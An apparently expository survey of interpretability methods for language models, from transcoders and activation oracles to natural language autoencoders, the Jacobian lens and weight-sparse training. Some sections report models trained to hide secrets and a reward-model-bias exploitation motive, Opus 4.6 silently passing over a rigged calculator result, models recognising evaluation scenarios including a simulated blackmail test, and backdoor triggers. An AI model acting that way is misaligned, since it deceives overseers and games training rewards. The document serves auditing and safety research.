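Merging a repeated feature into one latent saves space, but the penalty that encourages this can also favour merging separate steps. Once a latent is active in an early layer, having it write to one more layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new latent in that later layer adds much more. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, but the CLT graph did not.

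In 2026, researchers tested this on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which together detect whether each XOR is true. The second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if both XORs are true.

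A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer. The resulting graph has one step instead of the network's two, so it would wrongly predict that blocking the first layer's outputs from reaching the second makes no difference. Neither reconstruction error nor the replacement score can reveal this mistake, because the CLT's outputs are all correct.

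The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output in CLT graphs came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the influence built up steadily with depth. Zhuo and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, in which early layers received more latents than their difficulty seemed to require.

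For the Dallas prompt, the CLT found the intermediate step, and the swap to California confirmed that the model itself uses it. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a CLT could produce such a route by skipping a step. Tracing the prompt with both kinds of transcoder would partly check this, and Gemma's case is a reason to do so before concluding how many steps a model takes.

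### Latents near the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only the latents that were active on the original prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026), Li examined what happens when an intervention changes which latents are active. The table gives a small example with TopK (k = 2) in which an intervention lowers latent B's score by 0.05.

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
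|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

B drops out and C takes its place, so a tiny change in score causes two large changes in activation, and the graph misses both.

Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents TopK selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total change in activations. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every latent, including inactive ones, and then applies TopK again. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in predicting the next layer's activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

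On a subject-verb agreement task, however, the margin graph predicted the model's output less accurately. The latents that entered and left implied a larger change in the model's activations than occurred. This suggests that many of the switches are artifacts of the dictionary and have little to do with the model's own computation. The result is a reason not to read much into which latents appear in a graph, but it casts less doubt on the graph's predictions about the output.

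These experiments used SAEs, so the percentages may not apply to transcoders. The problem also depends on the activation function. In an SAE with plain ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU activations jump at each latent's threshold. Cross-Layer TopK keeps only the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers, so a high score in layer 30 can switch off a latent in layer 3, even though the model finishes layer 3 first.

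### Why a head looked where it did

Freezing the attention weights makes the graph linear, but it also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" in the first sentence promoted "Sally" at the end. It omits the important step, in which a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues point out that earlier methods could show this step, so their own graph is worse in this respect. The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits how the model identified this option as correct. The researchers found latents that are active on the correct option and play a crucial role in the answer only after further investigation.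 The interventions that check the graphs also hold attention fixed, so they cannot reveal what is missing.

One can apply the same decomposition to the attention score. If the vector at the current token is a sum of latent directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector at an earlier token is a sum of directions dⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then (leaving out the division by the square root of the head's size) the score is

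Σ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of latents. In the Aunt Sally example, the largest term should pair "this token is Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 latents at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs for one head, and 640,000 for the 64 heads in one layer of Kimi K2. Several heads may also share a single job, in which case none of them explains it alone.

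A sparse replacement for attention would deal with shared jobs the way a transcoder deals with neurons, by substituting a larger set of learned heads, few of them active at once and each ideally with a single purpose. Ameisen and colleagues consider this one of the most important directions for further work. Researchers have trained SAEs on attention outputs and used query and key matrices to relate latents to attention patterns. The joint account also mentions an extension of attribution graphs that covers attention, but at the time nobody had reproduced that extension on open models. CLT-Forge also freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list attention attribution as an important next step.

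Tracing Kimi K3 would also require freezing the learned scores it uses to combine the outputs of earlier blocks. This would keep the graph linear but leave the choice of blocks unexplained.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights and needs no dictionary of activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

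where v determines what a component responds to and u determines what it writes. The components must add up to the original matrix, and only a few should matter for any one input.

The dog and Paris patterns from the opening section, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), give a small example. Suppose a layer should turn dog into (1, 1) and Paris into (1, −1). The matrix

W = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, −1]

does this, although neither of its rows looks like a rule about dogs or Paris. It is the sum of two components that do.

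| Component | Responds to (v) | Writes (u) | Output for dog | Output for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (½, ½, −½) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Paris | (½, −½, ½) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sum of both | | | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Deleting the Paris component doesn't change the output for a text about a dog. Infinitely many other sets of components add up to W, but most would need several components for each input. The goal is therefore to find a set from which one can remove as many components as possible for each input without changing the output.

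If the components this approach produces add up exactly to the weights, no reconstruction error can hide part of the computation. The approach can also split query and key matrices in the same way as MLP weights, which is presumably why Goodfire's Dan Balsam expected attention to need a method of this kind. But exact addition does not guarantee that the components are the model's real mechanisms, and deciding which ones matter for an input still requires running the model with parts removed.

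The published evidence is also at a much smaller scale than for transcoders. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed parameter decompositions among the alternatives that had shown initial success in small-scale settings, when their own method already worked on a commercial model. However, the size of a parameter decomposition would grow only in proportion to the number of layers, not its square. One expert matrix in Kimi K2 has 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 14.7 million parameters, and one component of it has 7,168 + 2,048 = 9,216. About 1,600 components would therefore have as many parameters as the matrix. Using 8,192 components, four for each of the expert's neurons, would require about five times as many parameters as the matrix, and Kimi K2 has more than 23,000 selectable experts.

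## Turning internal states into words

A latent in an attribution graph has only an index number until someone gives it a name such as "Texas". Researchers choose the name by reading the text that activates the latent most, which is practical for one graph but not for a dictionary of a million latents. They can automate the work by having a language model label every unit in advance. They can also train a model to describe a whole activation vector, so nobody has to choose units first.

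### Labels and their scores

Researchers usually collect the passages on which a unit is most active and have a language model write a label from them. A second model, the simulator, receives only the label and some new text, and predicts the unit's activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI made this method standard in 2023 by using it to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, although most of the explanations scored poorly.

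Suppose a latent responds only to Texas, and the simulator predicts its activations from two different labels.

| | Dallas | is | in | Texas | not | Utah | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted from "American states" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |

Predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The broad label loses points only because the test text includes a near miss, Utah. A low score can also come from the simulator's errors. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that nobody knows how reliably one language model can predict another's activations.

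Their own method, PRISM, gives each unit several labels:

1. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread across that range so that the very strongest don't crowd out the rest.
2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups of similar text.
3. For each group, a language model reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and writes a label.

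If the five labels PRISM gives a unit are similar, the unit probably has one meaning. An earlier study called one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM gave it labels as different as numbers and indefinite articles.

PRISM also scores labels without a simulator. A language model writes ten texts that fit the label, and the target model processes them along with 1,000 random texts. The score (AUC) is the share of pairs in which the text written for the label activates the unit more than the random one does. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that produce one description per unit.

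| Units | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Scores in the last column are biased upward because each is the best of five labels. With only ten texts per label, the best of five labels unrelated to the neuron would still score about 0.61 on average. The neuron results are above that level, so using several labels does seem to help for neurons, but it brings no gain for SAE latents. Many of these latents may have only one meaning. The formula may also be partly responsible, because it counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse latent can tie by being inactive on both texts. Scores also fell for weaker activations, as they did in the neuron studies described earlier.

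Labelling one unit this way means processing up to 5 × 20 × 512 = 51,200 tokens, or about 51 billion for a million latents. At 14,000 tokens per second per node, the rate at which Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking, ten nodes would need about four days. Labelling a million latents in each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would take about eight and a half months, and labelling Kimi K3's 253 million expert neurons would take about three years. Using a smaller labelling model or processing less text would reduce these times. Producing one label from 20 excerpts of 64 tokens requires a fortieth as many tokens, but gives up PRISM's main advantage. Scoring takes extra computation, since the target model must process 50 new texts for each unit.

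Even a perfect set of labels describes an activation only as a list. If 100 latents are active, a reader gets 100 phrases and has to work out how they fit together.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder:

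h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without adjustment.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about instructions the target model had received before a conversation, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. The prediction task needs no labelled data, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

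The researchers also tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one set, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. When asked a single question, the oracle gave the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But on one of the three kinds of secret, methods that used only the model's outputs did better.

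An oracle can answer correctly using only information that a person could get from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text alone. The secret words are a better test than most because neither the prompt nor the model's reply contained them. The paper's proposed improvements include recording several layers and token positions at once and training on text that the target model wrote.

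The question can also suggest its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording raised or lowered the scores of oracles they had trained by about 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

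### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in that study, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions or correct answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

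The pair's score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation, E is an average over many activations, and every activation is first rescaled to length 1. If activations differ from their average by 0.8 (as a mean squared distance) and the reconstruction error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average would give 0.

A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer and reconstructor need initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This training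 gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The descriptions therefore begin as imitations of another model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The same step trains the reconstructor on these descriptions with ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to that of its initial version. The objective does not require readable text, and in early runs without the initial training, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE continued to rise.

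The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using a layer two thirds of the way through each model. FVE reached 0.6–0.8. They also ran five tests where they knew what information the activation should contain, and the descriptions became more informative on all five during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on text classification, where the initial training had supplied almost all of the ability. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests. The comparison is loose because the models and training budgets differed, but it is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

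A model that only read the original text would also do well on those tests. NLAs are more useful when nobody knows what to ask. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the other language long before the answer began, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

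### An audit for a hidden motive

For a more controlled test, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 whose motive they knew. It had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

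Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits, such as one involving chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. A typical successful agent got the model to show one of its habits and then found a description of that habit as a known bias of reward models.

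Several details of the set-up limit what the result means for a real audit:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the invented study in its own parameters. An auditor could do the same with a real model, but a description that names the study doesn't prove that the activation contained this information.
- The NLA worked at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located the motive. NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
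- Agents that could search the part of the training data containing the invented documents did well without an NLA, and adding one brought no benefit.

Agents with an NLA also failed at least 85% of the time. Still, only the NLA helped, although both it and the SAE were trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

### False sentences in good reconstructions

Suppose an activation has three components, which represent Korean history, formal style and a particular king. Its value is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its source text does not mention the king.

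| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Korean history | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| A formal chronicle of Korean history that mentions King Jungjong | (0.75, 0.6, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| A formal chronicle of Korean history | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 |

The second description contains a false statement but gets a much higher reward than the first, which is true and incomplete. The invented king even raises the reward if the verbalizer has no better way to indicate the period. A false sentence that doesn't affect the reconstruction doesn't lower the reward. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

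In the training results from the Claude models, the FVE roughly doubled while the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

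The researchers then deleted one claim at a time from each description. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Checking for repetition was more practical, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be correct.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, such as one that stored information in the order of the paragraphs. To test this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

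Claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, does not call even an implausible description false. If the description produced for a baking recipe mentions dogs, the concept of dogs probably plays no part in the computation, but nobody can rule out that it does.

In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A different method, an attribution graph, supported this by showing features for "ends in 91" that were active on the original problem.

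To test claims about a model's beliefs, the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. In a simulated blackmail test, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like this. Signs that the model recognised a test appeared on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These signs generally became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. The method can also miss obvious cases. In some blackmail transcripts, the model wrote down its suspicion, but the descriptions of adjacent tokens did not mention it.

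All of this takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took 16 H100 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours. Per parameter, that is about 16 times the GPU-hours used for the Llama oracle, ignoring the difference in GPU type. For Kimi K2, a verbalizer and a reconstructor covering two thirds of the layers would together have about 1.7 trillion parameters. Describing each activation then takes about 500 generated tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. The researchers consider this impractical for anything longer.

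### The Jacobian lens

A much cheaper method makes use of the model's own output layer. The logit lens, an older technique, multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix, as if it were already the final vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works only if the middle layer uses the same directions for words as the final one. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which first converts the activation to the final layer's directions:

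J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change at position t of layer ℓ affects the final vector at the same or a later position t′. E averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling.

Suppose a two-dimensional model's output layer maps (1, 0) to "Rome" and (0, 1) to "Paris", but a middle layer stores Paris as (1, 0). The logit lens would decode that middle-layer vector as "Rome". If the average effect of that direction on the final vector is (0.1, 0.9), the J-lens returns "Paris".

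Averaging an activation's effects over many texts separates what it tends to make the model output from its role in one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the concept of a spider raises the probability of "8", but its most consistent effect across texts should be on the word "spider".

For Kimi K2, each J_ℓ would have about 51 million numbers. The matrices for all 61 layers would have 3.1 billion in total, less than a quarter of the number in a million-latent SAE for one layer. Computing them with ordinary backpropagation would take 7,168 backward passes per prompt, one for each output dimension, or about 7 million passes for 1,000 prompts. Each pass can be used for all the layers. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and the usual output step.

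### A shared space for concepts the model can name

The J-lens study, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that the model also uses these directions to reason. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

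Several computations can use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It was most reliable for countries and least for number words.

The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a few J-lens directions with positive weights. They usually allowed up to 25 directions, about the number active at once. To test whether the J-space part of an activation has a special role, they split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

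| What the researchers swapped | Model asked to think of an item and name it: new item among its top five answers | Question with a hidden step: top answer changes as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate in the second experiment fell from 28% to 6%.

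The naming results are partly true by construction, since the lens picks out directions that affect the model's output. The hidden-step results are stronger evidence, because the swapped word, "ant", is not the word the model then outputs.

Other computations do not depend on the J-space. After Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer about the passage's language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but had essentially no effect on sentiment classification.

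The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when many brain processes can read it from a shared store. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method finds something significant in models, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into a post-hoc analysis of such results. The swaps support the narrower claim of a shared format for some concepts, whether or not the comparison with brains holds.

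It is less clear how widely the method works. In *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The replication computed the lens from 30 texts, and increasing this to 150 barely changed the result. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and 150 texts is far fewer than 1,000, so this does not contradict the results for Claude. But anyone who applies the lens to a new model should first check it on questions with known intermediate steps.

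Anthropic announced an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. The original lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, even though some positions produce very noisy gradients. The new version groups the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also filters spurious tokens out of the results.

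The J++ lens computes its gradients using the R-lens, an earlier variant that applies the RelP rules from the neuron-circuit study. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, these rules give cleaner results mainly in early layers, where the original lens is weakest. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more compute than before. Anthropic says the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

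### What each description leaves out

Researchers have applied three of these methods to models trained to exploit reward-model biases. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, which was accurate but too narrow to reveal the motive. The J-lens returned the tokens "reward" and "bias", which came closer, but a reader has to guess how the two words are related. Only the NLA's descriptions stated the connection, by mentioning known biases of reward models, but the NLA is also the method most likely to produce a false one.

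| Method | Preparation | Work to read one activation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labels | Up to 51,200 tokens of reading per unit with PRISM | Look up the active units | Labels can be too broad, and they don't show how units combine |
| Activation oracle | Fine-tuning on about a million examples | One short answer per question | The question can prompt a guess |
| NLA | Reinforcement learning on two language models | About 500 generated tokens | Invented details |
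| J-lens | One matrix per layer | One matrix multiplication and the output step | Single tokens only |

The J-lens has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words, and a concept without a common one-word name may not appear at all. The results also have no grammar, so the tokens "dog", "bites" and "man" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog.

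The lens can miss practised skills entirely. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered correctly and the numbers did appear. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become equally automatic with enough training, and the lens might then show no sign of it.

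NLAs can describe phrases and relations, but they may have a similar gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it, and a verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model could have the same difficulty.

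## Training models so that their parts are easier to explain

The methods described so far analyze a finished model as it is. A developer could instead change the training or the architecture so that the model's concepts are less entangled. Ordinary training encourages entanglement because sharing neurons among rare features lowers the prediction error, so the developer has to forbid the sharing or penalize it.

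Anthropic researchers tried a mild version in 2022 with SoLU (softmax linear unit), an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function keeps nearly all of a neuron's value when that neuron is much more active than the others, but shrinks a pattern spread over several neurons. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). In models trained with SoLU, more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept. However, these models applied layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. For the second vector these are 0.19 and 0.25, so normalisation restores the original (1, −1, 1, −1). Barez and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation, because the superposition moves elsewhere instead of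 disappearing. A model can therefore have more readable neurons and still hide other features.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a much stricter limit. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

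One method keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero. For example, if an update gives four weights the values 0.8, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, and the method keeps half of them, they become 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. The optimizer still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough. Training starts with a dense model and usually reduces the number of weights kept over the first half of the run.

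OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense, since nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

To see whether this made the models easier to explain, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The search learned which nodes to keep (neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream) and fixed every other node at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in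 dense models that predicted code equally well. When they deleted a circuit but left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on that task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. These components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

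A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a "bracket detector" over the preceding text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. Similarly capable dense models do too, which suggests that they use a similar average. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

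### What the zeros cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. A training run that takes a month for a dense model would take 8 to 83 years on the same hardware. Most of a GPU's speed comes from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with these circuits and about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues think that better software could recover some of the lost speed, but that no hardware could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones.

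When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant produces smaller circuits and better predictions. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect to train a frontier model this way. They aim instead for a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, whose circuits might show researchers what to look for in larger models.

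### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the pruning method could also produce circuits for behaviour the model did not have. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when", although neither word fits. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

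In another task, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names. The names had opposite genders in all the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many pruning runs found only this alternative rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using something other than this rule.

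Drori fixed deleted nodes at zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. The results also concern the pruning method and do not show that sparse training failed. However, they mean that the sixteenfold reduction needs to be confirmed with a method less likely to produce spurious circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a related problem in image models. Pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

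In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided both tasks and pruning by examining one MLP weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. For example, removing the weight might raise the loss by 0.0010. If the first restoration leaves 0.0002 of that increase and the second leaves 0.0009, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect and its opposite for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, its opposite accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

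| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passes on new text | Share that passes reliably across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. This test doesn't depend on pruning, so it is good evidence that sparse training helps. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable short explanation.

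### Bridges to an ordinary model

A readable small model would be more useful if it could explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

The bridges are trained to convert accurately between the dense and sparse models. Training also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and it penalises the sparse model when a hybrid's predictions differ from the dense model's. If this works, each layer of the sparse model should do roughly the same job as the matching layer of the dense model.

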